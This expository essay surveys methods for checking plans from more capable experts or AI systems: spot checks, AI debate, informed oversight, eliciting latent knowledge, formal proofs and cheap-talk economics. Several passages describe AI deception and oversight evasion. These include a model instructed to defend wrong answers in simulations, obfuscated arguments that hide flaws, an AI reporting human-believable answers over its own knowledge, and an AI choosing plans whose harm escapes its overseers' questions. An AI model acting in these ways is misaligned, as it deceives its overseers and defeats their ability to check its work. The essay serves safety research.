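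Zhang and colleagues give an example with *q* = 0.20 and a model that always answers adequately. The reviewer gets the first check right at least 98.5% of the time, and fatigue lowers this by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. The reviewer wants to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and reject a true one at most 20% of the time. The probability of accepting a false claim could be as high as 1 − 0.985 × 0.8 = 21.2% after one check, which is too high, but is at most 4.5% after two. The probability of rejecting a true claim is at most 3.1% after two checks, 19.9% after 11 and 22.0% after 12. Therefore, any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both targets.

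The reviewer doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance. They can keep a score that starts at 1, divide it by the chance in the formula after each passed check, and accept once it reaches 1 divided by the accepted risk, which is 10 here. The score is about 4.7 after the first passed check and 22 after the second. This rule keeps the risk below 10% even if the model adapts its answers to the reviewer's earlier questions.

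A value of *q* as low as 0.20 is hard to achieve with spot checks. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements: ten for availability and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the schedule has a single conflict, a random check has only a 1 in 100 chance of testing the requirement it violates. With *c* = 0.9 and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organizer would need 332 passed checks, whereas checking every requirement once takes 100. If only one question in five were random and the rest followed hunches, the number would rise to 1,663, because hunches have no guaranteed chance of finding the conflict. A reviewer who makes a mistake in up to one check in ten could have almost no chance of accepting a correct schedule after 332 checks.

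### Several small checks or one large one

Dividing a review into parts can help even when a check of the whole would be exact. Zhang and colleagues consider the claim that a 20-by-20 table of numbers, called a matrix, is the product of two others. The reviewer can multiply the two matrices and compare the result with the claimed product, or use a test by Rusins Freivalds. In that test, the reviewer multiplies all three matrices by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the two resulting columns. If an entry in the claimed product is wrong, at most one of the two possible values in the matching place of the random column can hide the error, so a wrong product passes at most half the time.

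One complete multiplication takes the reviewer as much effort as five short tests. The reviewer wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and reject a true one at most 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would do the complete multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so a reviewer using it could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. With five short tests, the reviewer would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and reject a true one at most 8.9% of the time, which meets both targets.

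This works only if the short tests are much easier. Each gets a fifth of the effort, and a true claim has to pass all five, so the reviewer must get each one right at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the complete multiplication. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of the complete multiplication, it met both targets too, and the advantage disappeared. The calculation uses invented figures for human reliability, and it compares guarantees, not measured error rates. It also doesn't show that dialogue helps, because a reviewer could run all five tests on a written answer without questioning its author.

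Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model answered questions and another challenged the answers. On 198 difficult science questions, the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without revision were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. The difference was also large for a pair of GPT models, but for a pair of Gemini models it was small enough that it could be due to chance. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 12 of 198, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model.

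The result was different on 513 harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 74% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. In these simulations, the questioner chose its own challenges and had no rule for how much evidence was enough, so the results do not test the theory's guarantees. However, they show that a model can question an answer it cannot assess and then accept it for bad reasons.

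### Adding an opponent

Many plans depend on human judgments, such as whether a contract clause is fair. The method that checked a million combinations in 20 rounds doesn't work for these plans, because it requires the recipient to put arbitrary numbers into a formula, and nobody can say whether a clause is fair when the first circumstance has the value 48,213. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the proof of IP = PSPACE fails when the calculation relies on a source that can only be asked for answers, such as a person or an outside database.

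In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change, and the other says that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function's steps, and the second objects to a single step that depends on a shared library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

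If an argument has four levels and each claim rests on ten smaller ones, it contains 10,000 basic details. A judge who reads the whole argument must check all of them, but a debate follows one path, so its judge checks only one. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE. This result still holds when the basic details are human judgments, unlike the result for a single expert.

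The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so the honest one can always find the false detail. Chen and colleagues point out that, in practice, debate also requires two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, one of which argues for the truth. Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described what is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to win. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but finding them may take more computation than either has. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is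 false but not which one, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it attacks a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that similar arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

A long plan can have the same weakness. A reviewer with experience of similar projects may be confident that a 500-step plan will not finish on time, but unable to identify the step that will cause the delay.

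Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem with prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a smaller claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns more points the larger the estimator's error. The two AIs repeat this process with the chosen claim until a person judges the final detail.

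With the ten ranges, exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. The prover gains little, because it can't identify a bad estimate any better than the estimator can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, averaged over many questions, the estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining by lying while using only somewhat more computation. How much more depends on how finely the prover divides its claims, because the computation includes a factor of 2³ᵍ for *g* smaller claims. That factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten.

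An honest prover can be sure of winning only if two assumptions hold. It must know the answers to all the smaller claims, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims rarely change the conclusion. For example, a claim that most of 99 studies support a drug is stable if 66 appear to support it, because at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If only 50 appear to support it, a single mistake is enough. The method rejects a true claim if the prover has no stable argument for it. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a later version corrected the definition.

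### Arguments with no room for error

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a simpler procedure that works for the same kinds of arguments. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case its author loses the debate, or picks a smaller claim at random to examine further. In the example with 66 supporting studies, if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so a random choice finds a false claim more than a quarter of the time. The guarantee covers each individual question instead of an average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

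If the chance of finding a false claim is 1/4 at each of three levels, one debate has a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie, and 191 debates have at least a 95% chance. With 99 claims at each level, a full check would cover 99³ = 970,299 details.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. This matters for plans because many of them work only if every step does. If a claim rests on 12 steps that must all be right and one is wrong, picking a step at random finds the error one time in 12. If there are three levels of such steps, the chance falls to 1 in 1,728, so finding the error takes 1,728 debates on average, as many as there are details to check. An opponent who recognizes the wrong step can still point to it, but if neither AI can find it, debate offers little advantage over checking everything.

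A plan with reserves is easier to verify as well as safer to follow. If an expert provides three independent ways to supply a hospital with power, the claim that the hospital will have power remains true even if the expert is wrong about one of them. Chen and colleagues found that one expert, with no opponent, is enough for a similar kind of argument, in which the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. The recipient can check a few of those judgments at random and use the expert's answers to verify the rest of the calculation. They suggest making judgments more reliable by rephrasing the question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

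### Plans without a precise claim

All these methods check claims that are either true or false, such as "this schedule has no conflicts." "This is a good plan for the town center" is not that kind of claim, because people may disagree about whether fewer cars are worth the lost parking, how many years of effects to count, and whose losses matter most. An expert can replace it with more precise claims, such as that traffic on the main street will fall by a fifth, and the recipient can then question the expert about the traffic model. But this questioning can't settle whether the precise claims, if true, make the plan a good one.

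Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work, contested judgments, and claims for which the evidence is unavailable from their guarantees. The traffic forecast belongs partly in the last group, because the recipient can check the calculation but not next year's traffic. They also warn that a precise claim may not express what the recipient wanted. For example, a schedule can pass every check for conflicts but have the main speaker start at six in the morning.

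The theory of debate allows vague questions by letting people judge the final details, but it treats those judgments as correct. If the judges share a prejudice or lack the background knowledge to assess a detail, the debaters' best strategy is to give the answer the judges would give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their method does not solve.

The recipient may also care about more than a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose private information in the transcript. A debate about a hospital's emergency plan, for example, could reach the right answer by discussing individual patients' records.

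## Whether people can judge a plan they could not have made

An organizer can check a conference schedule for conflicts because the organizer knows what a conflict is. But when a plan relies on facts that the recipient has never heard of, the recipient may be unable to tell whether it would work, even with every detail of the plan.

### The air conditioner

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a proposal to bring in cool river water and run it over nearby surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would not recognize it as a solution. *Strong uncontainability* moves the example to the 10th century and supposes that somebody happens to imagine the exact blueprint. That person still wouldn't expect the machine to cool anything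 until someone explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

The blueprint shows a compressor, a narrow valve and two coils of pipe. An explanation would add what happens to the fluid inside them. The compressor squeezes vapor until it is hotter than the air outdoors, so it loses heat there and turns into liquid. The pressure is lower beyond the valve, so the liquid evaporates at a temperature below that of the room and takes heat from the room. Even a blueprint with every measurement would leave this out, so a skilled smith might make each part correctly and have no reason to expect cold air.

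The expert could include the explanation in the same message as the blueprint, so the failure doesn't come from the lack of a reply. But the expert has to know which facts the readers lack, like the tutor whose student had never heard of a heart chamber. Readers who don't know that pressure affects temperature can't ask about it directly, but they can ask why the machine would make a room cold, and the answer would lead to the missing facts.

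This kind of ignorance doesn't affect every subject. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. *Strong uncontainability* adds that chemistry is known well enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however clever the chemist. It also gives a reason for doubt, since the people of the 10th century were as human as those of the 20th and still could not have foreseen 20th-century methods. Nobody has shown that the present generation is the first to know all the laws that matter.

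### The argument that people cannot check a powerful plan

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. One item on the list applies the lesson of the air conditioner to plans that come from an AI system. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A plan that would make a decisive difference, for example by preventing anyone from building an AI that kills everyone, achieves something that people cannot achieve now.
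2. The AI can produce this plan because it knows things that people don't, at the very least that these actions lead to that result.
3. People who lack this knowledge cannot work out all the results of the actions.
4. Therefore, no plan this powerful is one that people can check first and use safely only once they have checked it.

The argument is weakest in the step from the second claim to the third. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes a task in which one person multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks another to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The recipient could not have found the answer but can confirm it without any further knowledge. The third claim therefore holds only for plans like the one for the air conditioner, which depend on facts the recipient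 doesn't know and cannot easily confirm.

Working out *all* the results of a plan is also a demanding standard, and people build bridges without meeting it. Yudkowsky's reason for this standard is that an AI capable of such a plan could also kill everyone, so people would get no second attempt. The amount of checking needed therefore depends on how bad the worst mistake could be.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related argument. He asks what could make someone even 50% confident, before launching a powerful AI, that it would do something good. He gives two reasons why having people review the AI's plan would not provide that confidence.

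The first is that people could not assess the plan's content. He imagines a plan that arrives as an enormous string of data, which decodes into DNA sequences. These sequences supposedly produce a protein factory, which could then be used to build a factory for molecular-sized machines. A reviewer would struggle to confirm that the plan does this, and would find it even harder to confirm that it does nothing else.

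The second is that a real plan branches depending on what happens along the way. A short rule can replace a long list of branches, such as "take the door that isn't locked", which a traveler can apply by checking the doors. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and repeat until it finds a design that works. This is also a short rule, but it amounts to "do whatever then seems best to the AI". To approve the plan, people have to trust the AI's judgment, and reviewing the text gives them little reason to.

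### Checking compared with inventing

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, thinks that checking something is usually easier than producing it. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it.

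Christiano gave these examples in reply to John Wentworth, who had described a problem from computer science in which making something is easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a recipient does not have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can easily see that a 12-inch pile is tall enough, and can ask for a taller one if the pile measures 6.0000001 inches. Similarly, the recipient of a plan can send back anything too obscure to check.

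*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes one version of Christiano's intuition precise. It compares finding true statements about what a program does with checking statements that somebody else supplies, and proves that finding is harder in a specific sense. It also proves limits on both tasks, so the result does not mean that checking is always possible.

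The two sides disagree most about how much a reviewer has to catch. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers looks easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing one error meant a death sentence. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that threat either, and that people can safely delegate a good deal of work if cheating has a meaningful chance of being caught.

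Christiano accepts that an attacker has an advantage in software, because they can hide one flaw anywhere and the reviewer has to look everywhere. But he argues that a person can usually confirm the flaw once a second AI points it out. He looked at winning entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs with a hidden fault, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize most of the tricks after someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, since people would also fail to notice the tricks that were too good for them. He pointed to juries, which often cannot tell which lawyer's criticism is right. Christiano's argument also requires the second AI to find the flaw, and obfuscated arguments in debate show that it may be unable to.

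Wentworth's best example comes from sitting at a desk. A buyer can tell at once that a chair holds their weight. But over the years Wentworth has often found his neck getting sore at a desk, and only after some investigation noticed that the screen made him hold his head at an awkward angle. A reviewer can likewise approve a plan after checking what is easy to check, and miss a property that matters later.

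### Teaching the missing facts

The people of the 11th century fail in the example because nobody explains the machine to them. An AI that knows the relevant science could teach it to students, who could test each lesson as they went. They could pump air into a closed vessel and feel the pump grow warm, or wet their skin and feel it cool in a breeze as the water evaporates. Neither experiment requires trust in the teacher. After enough of these experiments, the students could judge the blueprint as they would an ordinary engineering proposal.

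Commenters on Soares's argument debated a larger version of this, in which an AI writes the textbook that future researchers would use to make AI safe. One thought that a group of intelligent people who spent months looking for loopholes in it would be very hard to fool. Another doubted that people could tell the real textbook from a clever imitation, saying that everyone has at some time been convinced by an argument and later realized it was wrong.

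The doubt is strongest where the textbook offers only arguments. People can expose a false claim about pumps by building the pump, but there may be no easy experiment that exposes a false claim about how a far more capable AI would behave. *Strong uncontainability* also leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would have methods that nobody could explain to people, even people who had seen them work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The change from the 11th century to the 21st doesn't settle this, because the students and teachers in that case have the same kind of brain.

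Teaching also takes time. A plan that people could understand after five years of study is of little use if they have to decide within a month.

### Testing the plan in parts

Yudkowsky's example also specifies that nobody runs the machine. If somebody did, the people of the 11th century would feel cold air and would not need a theory to believe that the machine works. People can test many plans this way. One commenter on Soares's argument suggested insisting on plans that people can read and carry out themselves, having other AI systems audit each plan as a whole and in parts, and trying small, safe steps before large ones. The commenter also wanted to test the auditors by giving them plans that the AI had not written.

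A trial shows how a plan performs under the conditions tested. The University of Waterloo lecture slides *W13 Review* include a short program with a section that runs only if a hash of the input equals 10. If the hash can take 2³² values, a random input reaches that section about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a tester could run the program for days without seeing what the section does. A plan can similarly contain an unintended fault that appears only under rare conditions, such as an unusual kind of storm.

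Testing each part alone also misses how the parts affect each other. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts, and these tests cover none of the pairs. For the worst cases, Yudkowsky objects that no trial resembles real use closely enough, because a system that is safe to test is by definition not yet able to do what people fear. This objection applies to plans whose first full use is also the dangerous one. It applies much less to a new battery or a new way to schedule trains.

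### Where the dispute stood in 2026

A programmer who reread Yudkowsky's list in 2026 thought that the item about checking was plainly wrong for the AI systems then in use. As of April, these systems were much better than the programmer at finding security flaws in software. They read whole programs and tried dozens of unusual cases overnight. Yet the programmer saw basically nothing in their work that a person could not understand if the systems explained it step by step. They were useful largely because they were fast and did not get tired.

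The reassessment also questions whether anyone needs a single decisive plan. An AI could help by improving safety research, or by demonstrating a danger clearly enough to convince legislators. If many modest plans are enough, people may be able to check each one, and the first claim in Yudkowsky's argument fails. Yudkowsky has held that such measures would not be enough. In 2022, Christiano predicted that AI systems would learn from many short tasks and speed up research by working alongside people, and the programmer judged that this prediction had held up well.

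Defenders of the list replied that it concerns much more capable systems. One gave the example of microscopic machines designed to destroy the chips that AI runs on. People might in principle understand the design, but they could need months or years to be sure the machines would attack only those chips.

The programmer objects that this defense depends on words like "powerful", and nobody has said how powerful a system has to be. That is a fair criticism of the argument as a forecast. But a system whose work people can follow does not refute the argument, just as explaining a water channel well to people in the 11th century would not have shown that they could judge an air conditioner. The evidence up to then showed that people can check a good deal of valuable work, but not where that ability ends.

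### What the overseer would have to know

When a plan is hard to judge from its text, an overseer can question the AI that wrote it, but may not understand the answer. In an interview, Christiano described an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an incomprehensible argument about physics. The overseer can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse everything that nobody understands and lose whatever such designs could have achieved.

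Christiano used the name "informed oversight" for the task of escaping this choice. An overseer who scores an AI's actions, so that training can reward the good ones, must know enough about each action to score it correctly. In his original example, the overseer wants original art but cannot tell it from plagiarism. If a copied painting earns the same score as a new one, training gives the AI no reason to prefer the new one. The overseer needs to know what the AI knows, in this case which painting it copied, and being more intelligent in general is not enough.

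An overseer with the same data as the AI may still not know what the AI knows. Training adjusts the AI until its actions succeed, and along the way the AI can pick up patterns that nobody has written down and that the overseer may never find. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a way around this problem. It assumes a known set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose a concealment. If the AI may have copied a painting that was supposed to be original, the hints could be a list of every existing picture, including the one it copied. If an overseer who tries hints at random picks the right one once in a million times, the penalty for copying has to be more than a million times the gain from it. The overseer also has to describe the set of hints and estimate the chance of picking the right one, and Saunders lists both problems as unsolved in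 general.

In a December 2022 conversation, Christiano outlined another arrangement, in which one AI model both makes plans and answers questions about them. The planner then has no source of data that the answerer lacks. But the model may plan using knowledge that it fails to use when it answers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting such knowledge out of a model. Suppose an AI guards a computer network, and its owner asks each morning whether anyone broke in. The AI could report its own conclusion, or it could predict what the owner would conclude from the security logs. The two answers usually agree, but they differ if an intruder has falsified the logs in a way that the AI can detect and the owner cannot.

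Training on answers that people have marked does not favor an AI that honestly reports what it knows over one that predicts what people believe. If people mark 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 20 of the cases, the first AI gets 980 marks and the second gets all 1,000. Removing the 20 mistakes would only make the scores equal, and the marks would then not determine which method an AI uses on cases too hard for people.

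Asking more questions doesn't help if the AI answers all of them by the second method. If the owner asks whether the logs are reliable, the AI will say what a person with those logs would believe about their reliability. This differs from a lie because the AI need not be trying to mislead anyone, although an AI with its own aims could exploit the gap between what it knows and what such a person would believe.

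One commenter, William_S, asked why an AI that cannot tell people whether they will be happy with a plan should be able to design a working fusion power generator. Ramana Kumar answered that people can measure whether a generator produces power and train the AI on the result, but they have no similar way to measure whether they will be happy with all of a plan's consequences. William_S then suggested rewarding an AI for criticisms that change people's minds about a plan. Changes of mind are easy to measure, but this would also reward persuasive criticism of good plans, so he thought the method would also need something like debate.

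### Questions that nobody asks

That exchange took place under *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, a short post by Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022). His example is the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby. Someone able to read the builders' minds would have found no thought about the flower. An AI could likewise destroy people as a side effect of some large project without considering them. An overseer who inspected its thoughts for hostile intentions would find none, and would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan unaided.

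A commenter called Buck proposed asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the outcome of its latest proposed action. Wentworth saw three ways this could fail: people might not bother to ask, nobody knew how to train an AI to translate such a question into a query about its own knowledge, and people might not know which questions to ask. Buck's question, for instance, could miss effects that people would never notice but would hate if they did. They could ask the AI what else to ask, but they would need the same missing knowledge to judge its answer.

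In the 1930s, manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons as the cooling fluid in air conditioners because, unlike several earlier fluids, they were neither poisonous nor flammable. It was sensible to ask about those two dangers, and the answers were correct. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that the same chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. The engineers understood how the machine cooled a room, but questioning them would not have revealed this danger, because none of them had thought about it. A question about the upper atmosphere might have started an investigation if somebody had thought to ask it.

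Several commenters doubted that a very capable AI would overlook people in this way. Kaj Sotala pointed out that people are a major influence on the world and a likely source of resistance, so a plan to take over the world would be unlikely to ignore them. Rohin Shah argued that an AI running on computers that people can switch off has to avoid easy plans that would alarm people, and that it would probably do so by considering how they would react. Wentworth expected people to offer so little effective resistance that the AI could ignore them.

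Another commenter, leogao, pointed out that a method for eliciting latent knowledge would reveal harm the AI foresees and doesn't care about, but not harm it doesn't foresee. leogao also noted that if an AI expects people to stop every plan whose harm it can foresee, it has a reason to look for plans whose harm it cannot foresee.

Follow-up questions therefore help most with the part of the problem that the air conditioner illustrates. A recipient who asks why the room gets cold receives an explanation they can test. If the recipient asks whether the plan is safe, the answer is limited by what the AI knows and how it reports that knowledge, and asking again improves neither.

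### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Recent mathematics directly tests the claim that people cannot check what they could not have produced. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some of these proofs are written in a form that can be verified by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. A mathematician can therefore accept the theorem without following the argument, trusting its author, or asking any questions.

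This refutes the general form of the argument. The AI had information that people lacked and could not have worked out, but they could still check it from one message.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem because, as the University of Waterloo slides put it, "You can only verify what you have specified." Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The slides also repeat computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of his own code, which he had proved correct but not tried.

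In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) criticized the idea that proving programs correct would give them the certainty of mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it and use the result. Proof checkers have weakened this objection for the steps of a proof. It still applies to the definitions, because people find out whether a definition captures what they meant only by working with it.

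### Which plans resemble proofs

A plan resembles a proof if the statement to be checked includes everything that determines whether the plan succeeds. Delivery routes, timetables and winning strategies for board games all qualify. A program also qualifies, but only for the requirements in its specification. For plans like these, it doesn't matter how much more the author knows than the recipient.

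Most plans for the physical world can only partly be checked this way. In Soares's example of the DNA sequences, a computer can instantly check which protein a sequence encodes, because the translation follows a fixed table. But any proof of what the protein will do in a living cell, or outside the laboratory, rests on assumptions that somebody has to test. Similarly, a checker can confirm that a bridge's calculated loads stay below the stated strength of the steel, but engineers still have to measure the steel and drill into the riverbed.

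A new drug depends mainly on facts of the second kind, and people accept it because of trials, not because of the chemist's explanation. A plan to change how a country is governed has neither a complete specification nor a harmless trial, so people have to rely on the explanation and on whoever gives it.

Recipients can use these differences when they decide what to ask for. One commenter on Soares's argument warned that people can tell good from bad in some kinds of plan but only believe they can in others, so feeling sure is not enough. Another replied that people could probably identify some kinds where they cannot easily be fooled, and accept only those. With a formal proof or a repeatable trial, the recipient doesn't have to rely on feeling sure. However, recipients who follow this policy will have to return some excellent plans, like the one for an air conditioner in the 11th century,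 and ask for something easier to check.

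## When the expert has aims of its own

The expert's motives don't matter for the parts of a plan that the recipient can check by proof or by trial. The rest depends on what the expert chooses to report, and an expert who wants a different outcome than the recipient does has a reason to distort it. Economists study this problem as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be verified.

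Suppose a town asks an engineer how high to build a flood wall. The best height for the town is between zero and one meter, and the town considers every height in that range equally likely. The engineer has surveyed the river and knows the best height. But a flood would hurt the engineer's reputation more than wasted concrete would, so the engineer wants the wall 10 centimeters higher than that, and the town knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance, in meters, between the wall's height and the height that side wants.

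### One message from a biased expert

The town can't simply believe an exact figure. If it did, an engineer who had measured 40 centimeters would report 50. If the town subtracted 10 from every report, the engineer would add 20, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior, the expert can in effect report only which of several ranges contains the truth.

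With a bias of 10 centimeters there are two ranges, divided at 30. When the engineer says "low", the town builds 15 centimeters, the middle of the lower range, and when the engineer says "high", it builds 65. An engineer who measured exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 away from either wall. Engineers with lower readings prefer the low wall and those with higher readings prefer the high one, so both messages are honest. A division at 50 would fail because the walls would be 25 and 75 centimeters, and an engineer who measured 45, and so wanted 55, would say "high".

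Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 40 centimeters here, so three ranges would need more than 120 centimeters, and only 100 are available. In general, *n* ranges are possible if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) < 1, where *b* is the bias in meters. A bias of one centimeter allows up to seven ranges, while a bias of 25 centimeters or more allows only one, in which case the town learns nothing from the message.

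The town's average squared error with two ranges is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no message. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of 18 and 29 centimeters. In the INDEX problem a longer message could always make up for a missing question, but here the town would learn no more from a 300-page report by the engineer than from the word "low" or "high", unless the report contained something the town could check.

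The engineer loses from this too. In this model, the expert's average loss always equals the recipient's plus the square of the bias, so the engineer's average loss here is 0.041. It would be 0.010 if the engineer could make a binding promise to report the exact height.

### How a conversation can draw out more

A conversation with the engineer can help the town, even though the town knows nothing about the river that the engineer doesn't. *Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists more extensive communication among the ways to get better information from a biased expert, along with consulting other experts and writing contracts. *The Art of Conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) had already shown how this works. *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) goes through an example with the same bias as the engineer's.

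The engineer first says whether the right height is above or below 20 centimeters. If it is below, the town builds 10 centimeters and the conversation ends. If it is above, a lottery determines whether the engineer may say more. With probability 5/9, the engineer then says whether the height is above or below 40, and the town builds 70 or 30 centimeters, respectively. With probability 4/9, the conversation stops and the town builds 60.

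An engineer who measured 20 centimeters wants 30. Without the lottery, this engineer could get 30 by saying "above 20" and then "below 40", and engineers with readings a little under 20 would say the same. With the lottery, saying "above 20" brings a 4/9 chance of a wall 30 centimeters too high for the engineer, while saying "below 20" always leads to a wall 20 centimeters too low. The average losses are equal, since 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.2² = 0.04, and an engineer with any lower reading prefers to say "below 20".

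Neither side can run the lottery alone, because the town would always choose to hear more and the engineer would choose whichever outcome he or she preferred given the reading. They can run it together by each naming a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment. They add the numbers, divide by nine, and let the engineer continue if the remainder is between 0 and 4. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot influence the result. The town therefore only has to supply a random number and doesn't need to ask about the river.

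Penn State's *Collaborative Research*, a summary of the research project on the art of conversation, says that a written report without dialogue loses substantial information, and that a face-to-face meeting helps even a completely uninformed decision maker. In the flood wall example the loss is large, but the meeting recovers very little of it. The average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and the typical error falls by about two millimeters. The summary also says that in many circumstances, sending messages back and forth brings no gain.

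Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no conversation, however long, can reduce the error below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.030 for this bias. A neutral mediator who can only make recommendations can't do better either, but can reach the same figure from a single message. In a scheme by Blume, Board and Kawamura, the engineer reports the height privately to the mediator. The mediator normally recommends a wall of 10 centimeters if the height is below 4, 18 if it is between 4 and 32, and 66 if it is higher. In about 0.8% of cases, chosen at random, the mediator recommends 10 centimeters regardless of the report. One message through this mediator does as well as the best conversation because the benefit comes from the randomness, not from the reply.

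The town gains far more by giving up the final decision. The best binding arrangement that Goltsman and colleagues found lets the engineer build any height up to 90 centimeters. The wall is then usually 10 centimeters too high, but the average squared error is under 0.009, less than a third of the error with the best conversation. The town has to bind itself in advance, because otherwise it would work out the right height from the engineer's choice and take off 10 centimeters, and the engineer, expecting this, would choose differently.

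### Longer conversations

When the bias is larger, conversation can achieve more than a single message. With a bias of 30 centimeters, a single message is useless, but two rounds can convey some information. The engineer first says whether the right height lies in a middle range or at one of the extremes. If it's at an extreme, a lottery determines whether the engineer may say which. Once the middle is ruled out, the remaining heights are so far apart that an engineer with a low reading no longer gains by claiming a high one.

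This works for biases up to about 35 centimeters. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that every additional round improves the result for biases between 12.5 centimeters and that limit, at least within the class of conversations they studied. For smaller biases, two rounds are as good as any number.

In *Long Cheap Talk* (2003), Aumann and Hart developed a general theory of conversations of unlimited length between one informed and one uninformed party who have finitely many options. They showed that the parties lose nothing by alternating between a message from the informed party and a joint lottery. The theory also describes which results such conversations can reach, though Wolitzky finds it hard to apply outside simple examples.

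According to Chen and colleagues, most economists view long cheap talk as admirable but precarious. The engineer's lottery is precarious because engineers with readings just under 20 centimeters would start to exaggerate if the town let them continue more often than five times in nine and changed nothing else.

### Telling the expert where it stands

So far the bias has been fixed, but it can depend on what the expert hears before speaking. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026), an employee knows the circumstances of a project and reports on them to a manager, who decides how ambitious the project should be. The employee wants a more ambitious project than the manager does, because ambitious projects teach skills that remain useful in another job. This gap grows with the employee's potential, which neither of them knows. Before the employee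 reports, the firm can give both of them an assessment of that potential.

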